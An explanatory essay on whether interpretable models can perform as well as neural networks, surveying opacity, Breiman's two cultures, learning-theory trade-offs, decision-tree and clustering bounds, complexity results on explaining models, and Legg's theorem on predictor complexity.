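# Can interpretable programs perform as well as neural networks?

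## What the question means

Most software consists of instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. In machine learning, an engineer instead chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the program's outputs match a large collection of examples. Neural networks, the best-known programs made this way, lead in image recognition, language and many other tasks, but nobody can yet explain in detail how a large one arrives at its outputs. An interpretable program is a model or piece of code whose workings a competent person can follow and use to predict its behaviour. Statisticians have argued since at least 2001 over whether interpretable programs can perform as well as opaque ones. The answer matters wherever people have to rely on a machine's decisions, including in credit, medicine and the control of powerful AI systems.

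### A network and its table of numbers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. A common version is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more stored number. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's answers with the right ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over. The code for running a simple network fits on a page. Two networks with the same code can do entirely different jobs, because the difference lies in the table of weights.

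A small network that sorts 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits, with one layer of 100 neurons between the 256 pixels and the ten possible answers, has 26,600 weights. A person could use these weights to work out the answer for one image by hand in about 74 hours, at ten seconds per multiplication. They would then know which digit the network picks, but would have little idea why, or what it would do with the next image. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

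Philosophers call this condition opacity. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) trace the idea to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to inspect. They also use Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how a particular run went. The owner of a neural network can have its code and a complete record of a run without understanding how the network functions as a whole. Secrecy also causes opacity. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque to outsiders because a company owns it. Publishing COMPAS would remove that kind of opacity, but a neural network can remain opaque even when anyone can download its weights.

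Neural networks are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because of superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept has its own combination of activity across the pair. This works tolerably as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but each neuron then responds to several unrelated things. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) regard superposition as an expected result of training densely connected networks, not a quirk of particular designs.

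Researchers therefore also look for larger units of explanation, such as circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour. In an image classifier, the circuit for detecting cars might include the neurons that respond to wheels and windows, and the connections that combine them into a response to cars. Superposition makes circuits harder to identify too, because one neuron may belong to several of them.

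### What counts as interpretable

The word "interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning, and people on opposite sides of the argument often mean different things by it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished several of these meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's categories.

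The strictest meaning of "interpretable" is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. A points score that a doctor adds up at the bedside qualifies, and so does a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions ending in an answer. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have over a million end points, yet any one prediction needs only 20 answers. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of the property, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work per prediction. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability roughly by giving people multiple-choice questions on the output of a formula and counting the right answers.

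Decomposability, or being readable part by part, asks less. Each input, parameter and calculation must have a plain meaning, even if nobody can hold the whole in mind. The generalised additive model is a good example. It adds up one separately plotted function per input:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With 60 inputs, nobody will work out y in their head, but anyone can see how the model uses age by looking at its curve. But the parts can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity. The inputs must also be meaningful. In one of his own medical studies, linear models approached a neural network's performance only with heavily engineered inputs, and by then they were no longer decomposable.

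Lipton's remaining category, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure and not the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the categories, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too simple, because a person can follow a five-question tree without knowing what search produced it.

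A program can also be interpretable in the sense that people can read it with tools or as a team. Lipton does not list this sense, but it matters more for large systems. The source code of a modern operating system can run to tens of millions of lines. No single person could simulate it, but engineers with debuggers, documentation and colleagues can find the part responsible for a given behaviour, read it and predict what a change will do. Statisticians usually have much smaller models in mind. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A readable substitute for a language model would be many orders of magnitude larger, so success with models that small is weak evidence that it would succeed too. The type of model also doesn't determine how readable it is. Lipton notes, for example,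 that a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Models like these are readable by construction. The alternative is to train an opaque model and then produce a post hoc explanation of its behaviour. For images, a common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if changed. This approach keeps the opaque model's accuracy, but, as Lipton stressed early, an explanation can be plausible but wrong. Doboszewski and Elder relate Rudin's objection that a second model that reproduces a black box's outputs shows only one way the black box might work. For example, ProPublica journalists built a model that mimicked COMPAS and displayed racial bias, but this could not establish that COMPAS reached its scores in the same way.

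Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into algorithms that people can understand, also starts after training, but its explanations have to meet a harder standard. Seet and colleagues describe a test by Geiger and co-workers in which the researcher writes a simple causal account of the network, swaps pieces of internal activity between two runs, and checks whether the account predicts the effect.

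### Breiman's two cultures

The dispute over whether making a model readable makes it less accurate goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). Breiman thought that nearly all of his colleagues assumed a simple formula generated the data and then estimated its coefficients. He sided with the small minority who treated the mechanism as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on new data.

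By that test, he wrote, accuracy and simplicity are in conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own invention, in which a hundred or so randomised trees vote on the answer, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he compared, but the margin varied widely. The forest's error rate was 3.4% against the tree's 12.4% in recognising printed letters, and 24.2% against 25.3% in predicting diabetes.

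Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, his random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, the usual readable method. He then scrambled the values of one variable at a time to see how much the forest's errors rose. This post hoc explanation of an opaque model was useful because it identified two variables that the regression had missed.

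He also observed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear formula, and many of the resulting formulas will usually come within 1% of the best. Researchers now call the near-best models in a class its Rashomon set.

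Disagreement began in the journal issue that carried Breiman's paper. In a comment printed there, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac wrote that his additive scorecard with 162 weights had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, though he did not claim that this would hold for every data set. Rudin quotes Breiman's reply that the Fair, Isaac method was an exception. Rudin herself argues from the abundance of good models that the trade-off between interpretability and performance generally disappears when outcomes are noisy, while in particle physics Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson wrote in 2018 that users of neural networks should expect a trade-off. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, still call the matter contentious. More recently, writers on AI risk have disagreed about whether a system that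 knows a great deal about the world has to consist of "inscrutable matrices".

### What counts as competitive

Breiman's grades for prediction measured only error on test data. Here, a program is competitive if it performs as well as the best available system on the task and needs no more computing and human labour than its users would accept. Choosing an interpretable program over the best opaque one may mean accepting worse performance or using more computing or labour, and one of these losses can shrink while another grows.

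Training a network takes a lot of computation because each step computes a derivative for every weight. Readable models have far fewer parameters, but searching for a good one can be slow. Seet and colleagues also point out that graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, speed up neural networks much more than decision trees. The small readable model tends to need less computation to run. The 20-question tree needs 20 comparisons, while even the toy digit network needs 26,600 multiplications.

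Benchmark tables leave out expert labour. Doboszewski and Elder, following earlier work by Rudin, argue that an interpretable model can generally be as accurate as a black box, but only if specialists build a good deal of subject knowledge into it. They argue that the real sacrifice may therefore be the specialists' time. They assert this as a general point and do not measure it.

Hoadley's comment describes the work involved in a simplified version of his firm's method for scoring credit-card accounts. Analysts began with 24 raw numbers, a year of monthly bills and payments. They derived hundreds of meaningful characteristics from these, kept about 100 and cut each into about ten intervals. They repeated this for about ten groups of customers, giving about 10,000 features. They adjusted some weights by judgement to make up for known weaknesses in the data. Sometimes lawyers and regulators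 had to approve the result, and for some products the firm rebuilt the model every 18 to 24 months.

The pressing problem in black hole imaging is time. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio dishes, published its first picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 in 2019, using data collected in 2017. The picture from its 2018 data appeared only in 2024. The existing imaging methods work, and Doboszewski and Elder do not consider them opaque. But the array now observes for about a week a year, and the first phase of a planned expansion would raise that to about three months. Neural networks appeal to astronomers because they could do much the same job faster.

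### Four separate questions

"Can interpretable programs perform as well as neural networks?" combines four questions that depend on different kinds of evidence: whether an interpretable program with equal performance exists, whether anyone can find it, whether its users can afford it, and whether having it would make the system safe.

Breiman's comparison shows how easily people confuse whether an accurate, readable program exists with whether an algorithm can find it. His single trees came from CART, an algorithm that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. CART grows a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. Rudin objects that Breiman mistook a limit of CART for a limit of trees, because there may have been an accurate small tree that CART could not find. Conversely, a proof that some readable program exists is of little use to an engineer who has no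 way to search for it.

A search that would eventually find a suitable program may take too much computation to be practical. Seet and colleagues imagine a decision tree that can use any function from a large library at each branch, with a penalty for every complicated interaction, so that complexity is added only where it helps enough to outweigh the penalty. Such a model could be both expressive and readable, but the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, and they doubt that it could compete with neural networks on most practical problems with current hardware.

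Readable systems are not always safe, and some opaque systems are reliable enough for their purpose. Credit scores from Fair, Isaac (now FICO) come from logistic regression, which the company chose partly for its interpretability, but Lipton observes that borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits without becoming better able to repay. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers labelled a first batch, a neural network trained on those labels found 2,487 new trails in the archive, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them without needing to know how the network recognised a trail. Doboszewski and Elder accept opaque methods only where the results can be checked independently, and they acknowledge that mistakes in astronomy harm few people.

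Mistakes can do more harm in medicine. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often because they received more aggressive treatment, so the model's prediction would have looked correct in a test on records from the same hospitals. But a doctor who could read the rule could see that using it to decide whom to treat first would delay treatment for asthmatic patients.

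## Theorems on when a small readable model exists and can be found

Unlike Breiman's comparison, a proof can separate the limits of decision trees from the limits of the algorithm that grows them, because it covers every tree of a given size, including trees that nobody has found.

### Readability as a restriction on learning

Proofs about interpretable models don't need an agreed definition of interpretability. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) starts with a class H of models that a learning algorithm may choose from, and assumes only that someone has judged some of them interpretable. These form a smaller class, H_I. Requiring an interpretable model then means that the algorithm must choose from H_I instead of H, and standard learning theory describes how this restriction affects the error.

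Let R(h) be the probability that a model h misclassifies a new case, and let R*(H) be the lowest such probability for any model in H. If an algorithm sees a sample of training cases and picks the model ĥ, its error splits into two parts:

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)]

R*(H) is the approximation error, which remains even if the algorithm picks the best model in the class. The bracketed term is the estimation error, which arises because a limited sample can make the wrong model look best. Moving from H to H_I cannot reduce the approximation error, since H contains every model in H_I. But it may reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that could fit the sample by luck.

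Suppose, for illustration, that the best network in H errs on 3% of cases and the best small tree on 5%. With millions of training cases, both estimation errors are close to zero, so requiring a tree raises the error rate by about two percentage points. With a few hundred cases, the estimation error might be six points for the network and two for the tree. The tree would then be more accurate, with a total error rate of 7% against the network's 9%. If the network's estimation error were four points instead, both models would err on 7% of cases.

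For an algorithm that picks the model with the fewest errors on m training cases, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

√((V + log(1/δ)) / m)

where V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. H_I never has a larger VC dimension than H, so its guarantee is at least as good. As m grows, the bound shrinks to zero for any class with a finite V, and only the approximation error is left.

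The analysis explains how some published comparisons can favour interpretable models while others favour opaque ones, but it is less useful for predicting which will perform better. The bound covers the worst model in the class, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that the model an algorithm returns may generalise much better. If H contains an almost perfect model, the estimation error for H may shrink like 1/m instead of 1/√m, which can cancel the advantage of the smaller class. Dziugaite and colleagues also assume that people decide what is interpretable without looking at the training data, whereas analysts often judge a model's interpretability after fitting it.

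### The majority of 21 inputs

How much approximation error the restriction causes depends on what the readable models are made of. Take 21 yes-or-no inputs and a program that answers yes if at least 11 of them are yes. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the program is one sum and a threshold:

answer yes if x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁ ≥ 11

A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs at least 2,048 leaves, or end points, to compute the same majority vote over 21 inputs. A leaf can correctly output yes only if at least 11 inputs tested on its path are yes, since otherwise the remaining inputs could still produce a no majority. That leaves at most ten inputs untested, so the leaf covers at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of inputs. Of the 2²¹ possible combinations, 2²⁰ have a yes majority, so the tree needs at least 2²⁰ / 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves for yes. By the same argument, it needs at least another 1,024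 for no.

The true number is far higher, because most paths contain several noes before the 11th yes. Whatever the order of the questions, each path has to continue until it has 11 yeses or 11 noes. There are 705,432 sequences of answers that end this way, and the smallest exact tree has one leaf for each.

Most of this tree is repetition. All paths with three yeses and two noes, for example, continue in the same way. Merging such paths turns the tree into a decision diagram that needs only 121 questions, one for each combination of zero to ten yeses and zero to ten noes.

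Allowing some error helps little if all combinations of inputs are equally likely. A tree that asks about 11 of the inputs and reports their majority needs only 924 leaves, but it is wrong 23.5% of the time, and no tree limited to 11 questions per case can do better. Asking about 19 inputs lowers the error to 8.8% but takes 184,756 leaves. Skipping inputs causes many errors because the majority wins by a single input in a third of the cases. If the data contained only clear majorities, with at least 14 inputs on the winning side, some tree with 11 questions per case would have an error of at most 4.3%.

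Even if every tree for a task is provably huge, a readable program for it may still exist, because a different building block may make the program short. Whether some tasks need a long program in any language is a separate question.

The choice of building blocks also matters in practice. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, trained decision trees to land a simulated spacecraft by imitating a neural network. Trees that tested one of the eight state variables at a time needed a depth of eight to solve the task and ten to perform about as well as the network. Orfanos then added tests on the weighted sums that the network's first layer computes. With these tests, a depth of two was enough to solve the task and three to match the network. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves and one of depth three only eight, although a test on a weighted sum is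 harder to understand than a test on a single variable.

### When shallow trees are enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, proved a general theorem about building blocks. They take a target c, which answers yes or no for every possible input and could be a trained neural network, and a family of simple tests. They then ask how well decision trees built from these tests can approximate c. A tree's error under a data distribution P is the probability that it disagrees with c on a case drawn from P. Its complexity is its depth, the largest number of tests it applies to any case. Their definitions are:

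- c is *approximable* if, for every distribution P and every ε > 0, some finite tree has an error of at most ε.
- c is *interpretable* if there is also one function f such that, for every P, trees of depth at most f(ε) achieve error ε once ε is small enough. How small may depend on P.
- c is *uniformly interpretable* if trees of depth at most f(ε) achieve error ε for every P and every ε.

Bressan and colleagues proved that if the family of tests has a finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities: c is not approximable, c is approximable but not interpretable, or c is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. Constant depth means that one number limits the depth for all distributions and all levels of accuracy. So there are no intermediate degrees of interpretability, in which the necessary depth would grow slowly for some targets and quickly for others.

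In the paper's example, the target is yes for points inside a ball and no for points outside, and each test checks which side of a flat cut a point lies on (the points on one side of a cut form a half-space). If all cuts must be perpendicular to the same axis, the ball is not approximable. In two dimensions, vertical cuts divide the plane into strips, and no combination of strips can distinguish a point inside the disc from a point directly above it that lies outside the disc.

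If the cuts may have any angle, the ball becomes approximable, because a tree can divide space into as many small cells as necessary. But the ball is still not interpretable, because the data may lie in a very thin shell around its surface, and the thinner the shell, the more flat cuts are needed to follow it.

The ball becomes uniformly interpretable if there is a margin, meaning that no data fall between the ball of radius 1 and a slightly larger ball of radius 1 + μ. A solid with flat faces then fits between the two surfaces, and the number of faces it needs depends only on μ and the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, an octagon is enough for a 10% margin and a 23-sided polygon for a 1% margin. A tree can check the sides one after another and answer no as soon as the point lies outside one of them. With the octagon, the tree classifies every point correctly with at most eight questions,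 whatever the distribution.

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can beat guessing. Suppose that for some depth d, every distribution has a tree of that depth with error at most ½ − γ, slightly better than chance. Von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees a weighted collection of these trees in which clearly more than half of the weight votes correctly on each case. Because the tests have finite VC dimension, a limited number r of trees from the collection can replace the whole. Replacing every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on, turns their vote into a single tree of depth at most r × d.

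If no such d exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth or less barely beat guessing. For any proposed limit f, a suitable mixture of these distributions is a counterexample, so c is not interpretable.

The single tree in this proof is a small random forest written out in full, and it can contain as much repetition as the majority tree. Constant depth therefore doesn't mean readable. Every function of 21 yes-or-no inputs is uniformly interpretable in this sense, because a tree can simply ask about all 21, and that includes the majority function with its 705,432 leaves. Bressan and colleagues also proved an explicit bound that holds for any family of tests. If trees of depth d achieve an error of at most ½ − γ under every distribution, then trees of depth

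(d / 2γ²) × ln(1 / 2ε)

achieve an error of ε. For d = 3, γ = 0.1 and an error of 1%, this allows almost 590 questions in a row.

The theorem is also limited to targets with two possible answers and to programs that combine a small number of simple tests, although it extends from depth to other measures of size, such as the size of a logic circuit. It allows a different tree for each distribution and level of accuracy. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computation it would take to find the tree.

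### The price of explainable clustering

Theorists have proved numerical limits on how much worse a clustering can get when it must be interpretable. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled points, such as customers described by age and income, into k groups. The k-medians version places k centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their nearest centres, while k-means uses squared distances. The boundaries between the best clusters may be slanted, so that each depends on a weighted combination of all the features.

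In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020) studied how much worse clustering gets when a decision tree with k leaves must define the clusters, with each question comparing a single feature with a threshold. The price of explainability is the objective value (lower is better) of the best such clustering divided by that of the best unrestricted one, for the worst possible data set. For two clusters, they proved that one well-chosen cut keeps this ratio below a constant. For k clusters, they found data sets on which the ratio grows at least like log k, while their upper bounds were proportional to k for k-medians and to k² for k-means.

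Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, almost settled the question for k-medians. They proved that the price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1))

The limit is 3.8 for ten clusters and 6.2 for a hundred. It grows like the natural logarithm of the number of clusters, k, and there are data sets on which no tree does much better than ln k. A simple algorithm achieves the limit on average. It starts from a good unrestricted clustering and repeatedly makes a random threshold cut that separates some of the centres, until every centre has its own leaf.

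The sum comes from cuts that rarely separate a point from its own centre but greatly increase its distance to its assigned centre when they do. Take a point at distance 1 from its own centre and at a much larger distance D from the k − 1 others, with every centre on a separate axis. The first random cut separates the point from its own centre with a probability of about 1/((k−1)D). For the next cut the probability is about 1/((k−2)D), and for the last it is about 1/D. Each such separation assigns the point to a distant centre, which adds about D to the distance. The D cancels, so the expected extra distance is 1/(k−1) + … + 1/2 + 1.

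The increase in clustering error is larger for k-means, because on some data sets even a single threshold cut multiplies the error by a factor proportional to k. Gupta and colleagues proved that the factor is at most of order k ln ln k, which leaves a small gap between the lower and upper bounds.

Explainable clustering typically does much better than its worst-case limits. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites experiments on several real data sets in which the price of explainability, the ratio of the explainable clustering's error to that of the best unrestricted clustering, was close to 1. This ratio also depends on which trees count as explainable. According to *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024), trees with more than k leaves improve both the worst-case limits and practical results. *SpEx* (2025) describes an extended kind of tree that can reproduce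 any k-means clustering exactly but is arguably less explainable.

### Finding a readable model

In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a huge number of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found one.

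Even a nearly optimal readable model can be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find an explainable clustering whose cost is guaranteed to be at most about ½ ln k times that of the best explainable one, where k is the number of clusters. So even if a data set has a readable clustering that is almost as good as the best unrestricted one, an algorithm that has to be fast on all data may miss it.

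Requiring a model to take a readable form can make it hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss rules with three alternatives, each a list of conditions. For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant (has a job and no past defaults) or (owns a house and has few debts) or (has a guarantor). Even if some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule when its output must have the same form, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

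If the algorithm may write its answer in a different form, the problem becomes easy. Any rule with three alternatives is equivalent to a list of requirements, each met by satisfying at least one of three conditions. In the example, one requirement is that the applicant has a job, owns a house or has a guarantor. With n yes-or-no inputs there are (2n)³ possible requirements, or 64,000 for 20 inputs. The algorithm starts with all of them and deletes every requirement that some approved applicant fails. The remaining list is accurate if there are enough examples, but it may contain thousands of requirements. The algorithm also needs more data, since the theoretical limit on the number of examples grows with n³ instead of n.

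### Answering questions about a model

Even when a model is already in hand, questions about it can be hard to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions more easily. They studied models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and proved these results:

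| Question about a decision | Decision trees and diagrams | One weighted sum with a threshold | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
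| In how many ways can the missing inputs turn out so that the answer is yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A ReLU network is one whose neurons use the max(0, …) function. The entries other than "polynomial time" all mean that no fast algorithm is likely to exist, and researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For a weighted sum, it is easy to find the smallest change that reverses a decision by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and changing the strongest first. This method fails for a network because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

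Networks are hardest, or tied for hardest, on every question. Between trees and weighted sums, neither is clearly easier. Even for a decision tree, finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They measure how much work a computer has to do, so a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs scores well even though no person could take it in.

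Questions about all of a network's possible inputs are also hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several as NP-complete or coNP-complete, including whether a network is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Deciding whether a hidden trigger exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks whose numbers are stored at limited precision.

Finding circuits raises the same problem, since even a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of neurons that might form one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed such searches in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) and found many of them intractable. Adolfi and van Rooij reached a similar conclusion about attempts to understand the circuits of cognitive systems in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023). They proved that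 the task stays hard even with many other obstacles removed, and that finding approximate solutions is also intractable.

But all these theorems concern worst cases. A theorist proves that a question about networks is hard by showing how to build networks that encode a known hard problem, and a network trained on medical records may look nothing like them. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Rivest proved that training a network is also NP-complete, even with only three neurons, yet engineers now train networks with billions of weights because the methods work well enough on the problems they meet. So hardness theorems don't by themselves give opaque models an advantage over readable ones.

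Some hard problems also become manageable when the quantity of interest is small. For example, deciding whether k points in a road network are enough to touch every road can be done in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the network. For k = 10, 2ᵏ is about a thousand, which a computer can easily handle. Short explanations may not always be easy to find in this way. The proofs by Barceló and colleagues suggest that, for neural networks with many layers, even small changes that reverse a decision can be hard to find.

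According to Orfanos, researchers have made the search for optimal trees scale in practice when each node tests one input. For oblique trees, whose nodes test weighted sums of the inputs, exact methods still failed at even moderate sizes.

### One function in several texts

Whether people can understand a program depends on its text as well as the function it computes. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by treating H as a set of representations, so one representation of a classifier may count as interpretable while another does not.

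Programmers sometimes obfuscate a program, which means making its text unreadable on purpose. A readable login program might compare what the user types with a stored password of 20 random letters. An obfuscated version stores only a cryptographic hash of the password, a number that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. It hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. For practical purposes both programs accept the same password, but a reader can see the password only in the first. Much more elaborate programs can also be obfuscated, under assumptions that cryptographers believe but have not proved.

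Somebody could also build the hashed password check into a neural network, because Barceló and colleagues proved that any logic circuit can be quickly converted into an equivalent ReLU network. No practical method would then recover the password from the weights. So no fast method can find the readable version of every network that has one. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

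Rewriting a network in a form usually considered readable can also fail to make it easier to understand. Orfanos gives an exact procedure for turning a ReLU network into an oblique decision tree. Each neuron outputs either zero or its weighted sum, so once we know which neurons are active (output above zero), the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The tree tests each neuron in turn, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern of active and inactive neurons.

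In one of his examples, a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons receives x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5. The tree asks:

- Is −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4 above zero? It is −1.35, so no.
- Is 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6 above zero? It is −0.3, so no.
- Is 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 above zero? It is 1.75, so yes.

At the leaf for no, no, yes, the formula is 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which gives 3.5, exactly the network's output.

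A tree built from three hidden neurons has eight leaves, and a patient reader could study them all. But each additional neuron doubles the number of leaves. The small digit-recognising network described earlier has 100 hidden neurons, so its tree would have about 10³⁰ leaves, and every question in the tree would depend on a weighted sum of 256 pixels. It would technically be a decision tree and would give the same answers as the network, but nobody could read it.

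In practice, a network uses only some of its possible patterns. Orfanos trained networks with 32 neurons on eight simulated control tasks, then removed the tree paths that the system never took while running. Of about four billion possible paths, roughly 240 to 6,200 remained, depending on the task. That is still a lot to read, and the shortened tree no longer matches the network on inputs that would have taken a deleted path.

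The conversion produced a readable program when the network was tiny. In one task, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. Orfanos trained a network with a single hidden neuron, converted it into one question with two formulas, and noticed that the car's velocity outweighed everything else in them. He simplified the program to a rule that pushes right if the car is moving right and pushes left otherwise. The rule scored 92.2, against 92.8 for the original, and the task counts as solved at 90.

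## Whether knowledge of the world forces programs to be large

The rule for the car in the valley is short because the task requires almost no knowledge. A program that answers questions about medicine or history needs many facts, however well its building blocks are chosen. Theorems about prediction and memory set lower limits on the size of such a program, but they don't determine whether people could read it.

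### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that powerful predictors have to be complex. The predictors are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates a sequence ω:

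K(ω) = min { length of q : program q outputs ω }

The endless sequence 010101… has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that can reproduce the tosses. The choice of programming language changes a sequence's complexity by at most a constant, because an interpreter of fixed length can run programs from one language in another.

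Legg proved that for some constant c,

if p learns every ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

In words, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

The proof builds a sequence that contradicts the predictor's every guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last digit it saw. A program that runs this predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess produces 101010…, so the predictor is always wrong. Another predictor might guess 0 twice and then repeat the second-to-last digit. It makes only one mistake on 101010…, but outputting the opposite of its guesses produces 11001100…, on which it is always wrong.

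The contradicting program consists of the predictor p plus a few instructions for flipping a digit, so its output has complexity at most K(p) + c. But p can never learn that output. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the output must have complexity above n, so K(p) must exceed n − c. The same argument applies to a predictor that gives probabilities, because the contradicting program can output whichever digit the predictor assigns the lower probability.

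The limit is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits. It contains one large number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce digits forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough digits, then takes its guess from one whose output matches everything seen so far. This procedure is easy to follow, but almost all of the predictor's complexity is in h, a number of about n bits that no algorithm can compute from n.

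Legg's other main result limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. It concerns consistent formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that never lead to a contradiction. If such a system can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", it cannot prove any of them once n is large enough, although infinitely many are true.

If the system could prove such a statement, a short program could list all possible proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and output the p in it. The program would only need the axioms, a search routine and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. It would therefore describe p in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the first theorem. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and language, the limit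 is around n = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But his result only rules out proving that such a predictor is completely general up to n. People may still be able to read its code, follow how it reached a particular guess, or prove something weaker about it.

### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

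Legg's predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including one designed to defeat it, but people don't write books to defeat a particular program. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns the million coin tosses followed by zeros, after about half a million mistakes. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats one block forever, even if the block is a million random digits.

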